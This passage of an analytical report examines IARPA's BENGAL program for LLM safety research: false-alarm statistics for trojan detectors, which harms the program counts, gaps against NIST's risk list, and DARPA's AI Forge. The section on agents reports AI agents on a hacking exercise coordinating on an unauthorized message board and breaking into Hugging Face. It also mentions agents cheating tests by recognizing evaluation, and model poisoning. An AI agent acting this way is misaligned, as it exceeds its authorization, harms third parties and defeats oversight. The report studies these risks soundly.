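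Flagged models could go through a second scanner. If it were equally good and made its mistakes independently, a model that both scanners flagged would have a 78% chance of being bad. TrojAI's experience suggests the mistakes might not be independent. False alarms were a problem throughout the program, partly because clean models can have what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, a classifier may have learned to recognize cows by the grass behind them. Two scanners could easily both flag a model for the same flaw of this kind. It is also debatable whether such an alarm is false, since an enemy could exploit the flaw even though nobody planted it.

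A lower rate of false alarms would help most, but showing that the rate is low takes many models. At a rate of 1%, about half the alarms in the example would be right. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester has to run the detector on about 300 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's first LLM round had 12 test models. If six were clean and a detector flagged none of them, its rate of false alarms could still be as high as 39%, at the same level of confidence.

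The same calculation applies to BENGAL's tools, as in the earlier example of users who try to assemble a secret. It matters less for invented statements because they are more common. The requirement for statistical confidence could show that a test is too small, but the draft does not require teams to run tests in which problems occur as often as they would in real use.

### Results so far

Neither IARPA nor Los Alamos appears to have published an evaluation of any BENGAL project. The figures for Pennsylvania's text detector come from the researchers' own paper, and the University of Illinois has given no figures for CEDAR's method. A team that started in January 2026 would have reached its third test by the end of October, so Los Alamos may already have results.

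IARPA didn't promise in the BENGAL draft to make the test results public. TrojAI's leaderboard let outsiders follow the teams' progress during that program, but SIGNAL Media reported near its end that IARPA might not release the testers' final report.

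## How an intelligence purpose selects which failures are studied

IARPA pays for research that helps intelligence agencies, so it has reason to study some failures of language models and leave others alone. A critic could turn this into an objection with three premises:

1. IARPA counts as failures the outputs that mislead an analyst, release a secret or help an adversary.
2. Harm to anyone else, such as a person whom a report wrongly describes, therefore falls outside the program unless it also harms the agencies' work.
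3. Funding changes what researchers study, so the program draws them away from harms to other people.

IARPA's documents largely support the critic's account of what the agency counts as a failure. They give less support to the claim about other people, because one false statement often harms both the analyst and the person it describes. Funders have changed the direction of language research before, but with more money than BENGAL has and by other means.

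### What IARPA counts as a failure

In its slides for bidders, IARPA (2023) said that vulnerabilities and threats "prevent safe adoption of the technology within the IC". The draft technical description defines each failure by its harm to the agencies. Hallucinations matter because they lead to bad analysis and bad decisions, and leaks because they threaten national security. Every proposal had to explain how its approach would help the IC adopt generative AI safely.

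That requirement limits the choice of harms and also presupposes that agencies will adopt the models. A team could propose a better way to catch invented statements in summaries, but it would have had trouble meeting the requirement with a study of whether analysts should use models for summaries at all. The one exception was IARPA's invitation to study whether hallucinations are inevitable, since strong evidence that they are might persuade an agency not to use models for some tasks.

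The 2023 documents contain two exceptions. IARPA wanted applications to avoid "toxic outputs", which can hurt people who never see an intelligence report, and it listed removing information about an individual as a possible unlearning project. It has since dropped the reference to toxic outputs, and its current page mentions only information "deemed sensitive", without specifying to whom.

### Harm to people outside the agencies

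Suppose a model summarizes forty reports on arms smuggling and confuses a smuggler with a schoolteacher of the same name. An analyst reads in the summary that the teacher met the buyers, and the teacher may lose a visa or go to prison as a result. The error harms someone outside the agencies, but it also misleads the analyst, so BENGAL covers it as an ordinary hallucination. A tool that traced the claim to its source would help both the analyst and the teacher. BENGAL covers most false statements about people for the same reason, so the critic can't count them as excluded.

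A true statement that exposes private information can fall outside the program. Suppose the model correctly infers from scattered social media posts that the teacher has a serious illness. It has exposed something about him that has no bearing on smuggling, but it hasn't misled the analyst or released a government secret.

Errors that fall unevenly are also easy to miss. Suppose the agency's reports name 1,000 people. For 900 of them, the model confuses identities 1% of the time, making 9 errors. The other 100 have names that translators spell in several ways, and the model confuses 10% of them, making 10 errors. One tool removes all 9 errors in the larger group, and another removes 6 of the 10 in the smaller group. A team that counts total errors will prefer the first tool, although it does not reduce errors for the people most at risk. The agency would object only if its analysts worked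 mainly on the smaller group.

The least obvious case concerns inferences, which IARPA wants to preserve. Suppose the model writes that the teacher "may be a courier". If missing a real courier harms the agency nine times as much as a wasted inquiry, it does best to report any suspicion with a probability above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the harm to an innocent man also counts, and equals eight wasted inquiries, a false alarm does nine units of harm instead of one, and the threshold rises to 9/(9 + 9), or 50%. The tool's designer has to choose a threshold, and the right choice depends on whose harm the designer counts. IARPA's draft rules allow a team to count harm to the teacher, but don't require it.

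In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) give reasons to take such harms seriously. They hold Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, AI systems used for targeting in Gaza, partly responsible for a heavy civilian death toll because the systems collected and used personal information in error-prone ways. They acknowledge that these systems are not LLMs, so the systems are a precedent and not direct evidence. But they also describe a contractor, Primer Technologies, that advertised a platform for writing targeting reports automatically from open sources. The advertisement doesn't show that anyone used the platform this way, but it does show that the company considers summarizing documents, which is BENGAL's concern, close to choosing targets.

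### Whether funding changes what researchers study

The most detailed recent study of how security agencies word their calls for research is *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, by Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024). They downloaded 46,175 solicitations from the federal grants database, kept 7,187 Defense Department documents issued between 2007 and 2023, and used search and clustering software to choose some for close reading.

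They found that even calls for "basic" research steered applicants toward military uses. One 2024 fellowship call defined basic research as having no specific application in mind, then immediately required it to relate to long-term national security needs. They also identified a recurring pattern they call "one small problem", in which officials praise a technique, admit that it has a weakness, and offer money for research on the weakness. IARPA is not part of the Defense Department, so its solicitations were not in the collection, but BENGAL's problem statement follows the same pattern. It describes LLMs as presenting "massive opportunities" and their vulnerabilities as an obstacle.

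Solicitations show what officials hoped to buy, but researchers may have studied something else. Widder and colleagues accept that studying the contracts would deepen their analysis, and they describe their readings as indicative. Some of their evidence suggests that the funders followed the researchers, since officials took up new techniques shortly after these became prominent in academic work. In 2017 and 2018, officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the family of methods behind LLMs. They barred applicants from using it in several calls, but the field adopted it anyway.

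The history of language technology provides better evidence of influence. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, encouraged researchers it funded to attend shared evaluations, where teams compete on the same task. *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023), which cites Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland's *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (2012) on this point, adds that participants went on to found and lead new areas of the field. Benchmarks and shared tasks came to strongly influence how researchers build models. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers about what had shaped their field. According to Widder and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the interview study, the department's switch from "patient" funding to benchmarks affected the field's course and culture. Interviews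 can show how this happened, though not the size of the effect.

In that history, the influence spread through shared tasks and scores, which drew in researchers well beyond those DARPA funded. TrojAI worked the same way, with a leaderboard open to outsiders. BENGAL lets each team set its own measures, so it lacks this mechanism, which has the best-documented effect on what other people study.

The strongest causal evidence comes from *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), a study of Air Force grants to small firms. In "conventional" competitions, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In "open" ones, firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The researchers compared firms that narrowly won a grant with firms that narrowly missed one, since the two groups are likely to be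 similar in other respects.

| Effect of winning, in percentage points | Open | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Later defense contract outside the grant program | +11.4 | No positive effect |
| Later venture capital investment | +12 | No positive effect |
| Patent | +8.9 | No positive effect |

Winning a conventional grant made a firm more likely to win another from the same program, which Howell and colleagues regard as a sign of insularity. The way a funder words a call can therefore change what the funding produces. But these findings concern firms' contracts and patents, not the subjects that academics choose.

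BENGAL falls between the two models because IARPA set the topics but let teams choose their own projects. This freedom partly answers the critic, since a team can propose a problem or a method that IARPA's officials hadn't thought of. But firms in the open competitions were still guessing what the Air Force would want, and BENGAL's bidders likewise had to guess what the IC would want.

BENGAL is also too small to redirect a field. Its funding ceiling works out to at most $10 million a year for the five teams. The Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024, about 180 times as much. Researchers in many countries already study hallucination without IARPA's money.

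The effect on a single university could be larger. Carnegie Mellon, one of the five prime performers, gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, as Widder and colleagues report. A laboratory that depends on security agencies may choose its staff and its students' projects to suit them. If so, the cause is security funding as a whole, to which BENGAL adds little.

### BENGAL and NIST's twelve risks

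A list of risks drawn up for another purpose makes it easier to see what IARPA has left out. The generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines twelve risks for organizations of every kind. NIST included only risks for which there was already some evidence, and its advice is voluntary. The comparison below uses BENGAL's three current topics and, where they are vague, the fuller descriptions in the 2023 draft.

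| NIST's risk | Coverage by BENGAL | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation (hallucination) | Covered | It has its own topic |
| Data privacy | Partly covered | Unlearning could remove facts about a person, but no topic deals with how developers collect them |
| Information integrity | Partly covered | Teams help analysts judge false material, but don't try to stop people producing it |
| Information security | Partly covered | Teams work on poisoned inputs, but not on AI-assisted hacking |
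| Value chain and component integration | Partly covered | Teams may check the sources of training data, but not other suppliers' components |
| Human-AI configuration (including over-reliance) | Absent | No topic examines how far analysts trust a model |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Absent | IARPA no longer lists the bias topic, which covered part of it |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Absent | IARPA dropped its reference to toxic outputs |
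| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Absent | IARPA mentions hazardous uses in general, but has no topic on them |
| Environmental impacts | Absent | No topic |
| Intellectual property | Absent | No topic |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Absent | No topic |

BENGAL covers one risk on the list, partly covers four and omits seven. The count alone proves little, because a small two-year program can't be expected to address every risk on a list meant for all organizations. A program on medical records would also omit most of them.

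The absent risks are more informative. Five of the seven mainly hurt people outside the agencies, as the critic would predict. These are people harmed by pollution, bias, hateful content, abusive images or the copying of their work.

The other two, help with building weapons and over-reliance, don't fit. Helping to build weapons is a well-known way for a model to serve an adversary, and over-reliance directly misleads analysts. If IARPA chose topics only by their importance to intelligence, both should be near the top of its list. Its rules for bidders suggest more ordinary reasons. IARPA limited the program to subjects that other government programs didn't already address, which may explain why weapons are missing. It also excluded research that wouldn't produce a working prototype. This discourages experiments on how analysts use a model, because they produce knowledge about people rather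 than software.

Whether privacy is covered depends on who decides what is secret. NIST warns that a model may correctly infer private facts about a person by "stitching together information from disparate sources", a process IARPA calls aggregation. Software that detects attempts to locate a secret drone unit could also detect attempts to discover the schoolteacher's illness, if someone entered his illness as a fact to protect. An agency has much less reason to enter the illness than the drone unit's location.

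### When an analyst trusts a model too much

NIST calls excessive deference to automated systems "automation bias". It expects people to rely too heavily on generative AI partly because the technology is becoming more reliable. An analyst who hasn't found an error in a summary for a month may stop looking for them. NIST also describes the opposite mistake, in which experts avoid a useful system because they distrust it without good reason.

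Over-reliance matters for BENGAL because it can cancel the benefit of a tool that works. Suppose a model's summaries contain 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, and an analyst who checks them all catches 7. The agency installs a detector that flags 5 of the 10 errors, and the analyst recognizes all 5 as wrong. If she checks the other statements as carefully as before, she catches 70% of the remaining errors and misses 1.5 on average. If she assumes that unflagged statements are correct, she misses 5, compared with 3 without the detector.

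| How the analyst treats unflagged statements | Errors she misses |
|---|---|
| No detector; she checks everything | 3 |
| Detector; she checks as carefully as before | 1.5 |
| Detector; she catches 40% of the remaining errors | 3 |
| Detector; she no longer checks | 5 |

The detector performs equally well in the last three rows, so scoring the software alone would show no difference between them. Testers have to watch analysts use the tool to know whether it helps.

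Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. A team could give analysts summaries with known errors, let half the analysts use the detector, and count both the wrong statements they accept and the sound ones they reject. It could also vary the wording to see whether "may be preparing to deploy" makes readers more careful than "is preparing to deploy". Much of the hallucination topic depends on the value of hedged inferences, which in turn depends on whether hedging makes readers more careful. The study that warned of anchoring among experts sorting interviews did not test intelligence analysts.

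IARPA's draft rules would allow a team to run this kind of experiment but don't require it. The software must have a user interface, but the draft sets no test of what happens when an analyst uses it. The 2023 subtopic on finding analysts' blind spots came closest to studying how analysts think with a model, but IARPA dropped it along with the rest of the bias topic. In the remaining topics, the program studies users' behavior mainly to detect whether they are trying to extract a secret.

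DARPA treats the problem more directly in a newer program. Its June 2026 research roadmap, *AI Forge*, warns that software that automatically explains a model's behavior may produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead to over-trust. The warning could apply to Pennsylvania's text detector. Even if the reasons the detector lists are accurate, an agency would need to know whether they make analysts too ready to accept its verdict.

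### Agents that act

BENGAL's topics cover what a model reads and writes. An agent can also run commands, send messages and change files, and it can do harm without writing anything false.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking exercise broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging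 Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their independent account doesn't cover everything.

None of BENGAL's topics fits this failure well. Suppose one agent tells another that a server still accepts an old password. The statement may be true, well supported and from a reliable source, in which case a hallucination detector would rightly pass it. The harm begins when the second agent uses the password. The topic on information flow comes closest, because the agents were sharing information they shouldn't have had, but IARPA describes that topic in terms of a user and a model, not hundreds of models working together.

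The age of the topics explains this omission better than the intelligence purpose does. IARPA wrote them in 2023, when most people used LLMs to produce text, and has changed them little since, apart from removing the one on bias. An intelligence sponsor has strong reasons to study agents, because agencies are adopting them eagerly and one that could search several classified databases might do more damage than any chatbot.

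Teams can still study agents. Adams says CEDAR's work on simulated outcomes is meant partly to make models safer before they act, but that work is a small part of a project about hallucination.

IARPA's other recent work on AI is mostly about building things. In April 2026 it launched five programs that Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, describes:

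- ARCADE is to produce an assistant for designing electrical circuits.
- COSMIC is to combine commercial satellite data with public location information, and to build an agent system that answers intelligence questions.
- DECIPHER is to interpret slang, jargon and coded language as it changes.
- LocUS is to work out where somebody filmed a video from its sound and images.
- MOVES is to assess neurological conditions from video.

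COSMIC is the only one that Smith describes as using agents, and it aims to build an agent system rather than study how such systems fail. Its developers will presumably test it, but developers usually test whether a system answers questions correctly. Such tests might not reveal the kind of damage that the Hugging Face agents did while pursuing an assigned task.

MOVES also illustrates a harm that BENGAL's definitions miss. Smith mentions uses in both healthcare and intelligence. If the software correctly concludes from a video that a foreign official has Parkinson's disease, the analyst gets an accurate and possibly valuable assessment, but the official can no longer keep the illness private. Many people would consider that a legitimate part of spying on a government, but fewer would accept it if the person in the video were the official's driver.

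#### What AI Forge adds

AI Forge covers many of the problems that BENGAL leaves out. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. Its roadmap sets out fifteen research challenges, many of which concern agents. One is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps. Another is to build a "sandbox", a restricted environment for untrusted agents that would also stop agents from carrying secrets between classification levels. DARPA also wants groups of agents to keep working safely after an adversary has taken over some of them, and it wants tests that agents can't cheat by recognizing that they are being tested.

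The format deals with BENGAL's problem of aging topics. DARPA plans to update the roadmap every six months, and projects run in six-month cycles, according to *Frontier AI for National Security*, slides by the program's manager (Marge, 2026). NIST is separately researching how to measure and evaluate agents, according to its slides for a public webinar (NIST, 2026).

This supports one reply to the critic, which is that other agencies can fund what IARPA does not. They already fund research on agents. AI Forge, also a national security program, shows that a security purpose is compatible with studying both agents and over-trust.

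It is less reassuring about people outside the agencies. DARPA mentions individual privacy and "life-or-death consequences" in its introduction, but none of the fifteen challenges is about unequal errors between groups or harm to civilians. Finding the same gap in two agencies' programs supports the critic more strongly than finding it in BENGAL alone.

The roadmap also gives an unusually clear example of a funder settling a question in advance. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use, gives an adversary an ongoing opportunity to poison it. DARPA "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make the practice secure, so a team that suspected the opposite would have to seek funding elsewhere.

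Whether this research could find other funding depends on the subject. Civilian funders can pay for research on continual learning, and academics have studied bias against groups for years without IARPA's help. But outsiders can't easily study errors about people in intelligence reports, because the reports are secret and the people in them may never learn that they are there. Only the agencies, or someone they give access to the reports, can count those errors. If the agencies don't pay for such research, it probably won't happen.

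### Problems that the purpose brings in

An intelligence purpose also leads researchers to problems that others have neglected. NIST's list, for example, includes false output but not the loss of sound inferences, which IARPA also considers a problem. An organization that followed NIST's list might reasonably install a strict filter and consider the matter closed, even if the filter also removed sound inferences.

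IARPA's interest in aggregation and sources' intentions also goes beyond the usual tests, which check whether a model states a secret outright or whether a claim is true. IARPA refused to fund output filters, which pushed teams toward the harder question of what information remains in a model's parameters.

These problems exist outside intelligence work. A hospital that wants to publish statistics has to consider whether readers could combine them to identify a patient. A doctor would want a summary of a patient's records to mention that the patient may have stopped taking her tablets, even if no note says so, and to label this as an inference. An editor needs to know whether five reports have one origin. Good tools for analysts could be adapted for all three uses.

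That can happen only if the teams publish, as Dugan and colleagues have begun to do. Carnegie Mellon's policy, cited by Widder and colleagues, is that military-funded research should by default be free of publication restrictions, but it allows exceptions.

A hospital that adopted a published aggregation detector would still have to supply its own list of facts to protect and its own estimate of what attackers know. It would also have to choose its own balance between missed warnings and false alarms, because the balance that suits an intelligence agency may be wrong for patients.

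### Critics and defenders of commercial models

The choice of which failures to study is part of a larger dispute over whether agencies should use commercial models at all. BENGAL's teams have to make their tools work across different models, and most of the models that agencies buy are commercial.

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that policymakers have worried too much about models helping someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and too little about intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armed forces already use AI. The first of their two main arguments concerns personal data. Developers train commercial models on information about ordinary people, some of it scraped from the web and some bought from data brokers. That information is also useful for surveillance, so anyone with access to a model, including a foreign adversary, may be able to use it that way.

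The other part concerns security. A military system built on a commercial model has the same weaknesses, and an adversary can look for them in the commercial version. Khlaaf and colleagues cite attacks that recover training data or copy a model's behavior using only ordinary queries. They conclude that it may be necessary to remove personal data from the training data of commercial models and to keep military AI separate from those models.

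DARPA accepts that commercial models fall short but draws the opposite conclusion, that the government should bring companies, universities and agencies together to fill the gap. It argues that companies neglect national security needs because meeting them brings no immediate profit. Marge states, "The market will not solve this organically." Companies would provide computing power and access to their best models, and advise on the choice of projects. In return, they would get early software, intellectual property, a supply of talented researchers and help with security clearances.

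The slides offer no evidence for the claim about the market, which holds for some of BENGAL's topics better than others. Banks and law firms lose money when a model invents a fact, so developers have a strong commercial reason to reduce hallucination, but few customers need a model that keeps track of security classifications. The partnership also lets companies influence which of their own products' weaknesses researchers study, for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

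The two sides disagree mainly about whether research can fix the weaknesses well enough and soon enough. On personal data, the evidence so far supports the critics, who propose keeping such data out of training. This would be unnecessary if developers could reliably remove the data afterwards, but the unlearning audits of 2026 found that information that seemed to have been removed often remained. The evidence on security is more mixed. Keeping secrets out of training, the usual precaution, limits what a commercial model can leak but doesn't fix any flaws the model already had.

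Khlaaf and colleagues also want anyone who proposes a military use of AI to make a specific claim about its fitness that tests could disprove. BENGAL partly meets this demand because every team has to set numerical targets, but those targets are for the team's tool. Even if a detector meets its target of catching 80% of invented statements, a model used with it may still be unfit to summarize reports about people the agency might act against.

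A partly successful tool might even do harm by encouraging wider use of the model. Suppose an agency lets a model write 100 reports a month, and 10 contain a serious error. A new tool halves the error rate, so the agency feels reassured and raises the number of reports to 300. It now gets 15 bad reports a month. Whether that is a loss depends on who would otherwise have written the other 200 reports, and how often they would have been wrong. Before expanding the model's work, the agency can find out how often people make serious errors by checking a sample of their reports against the same standard.
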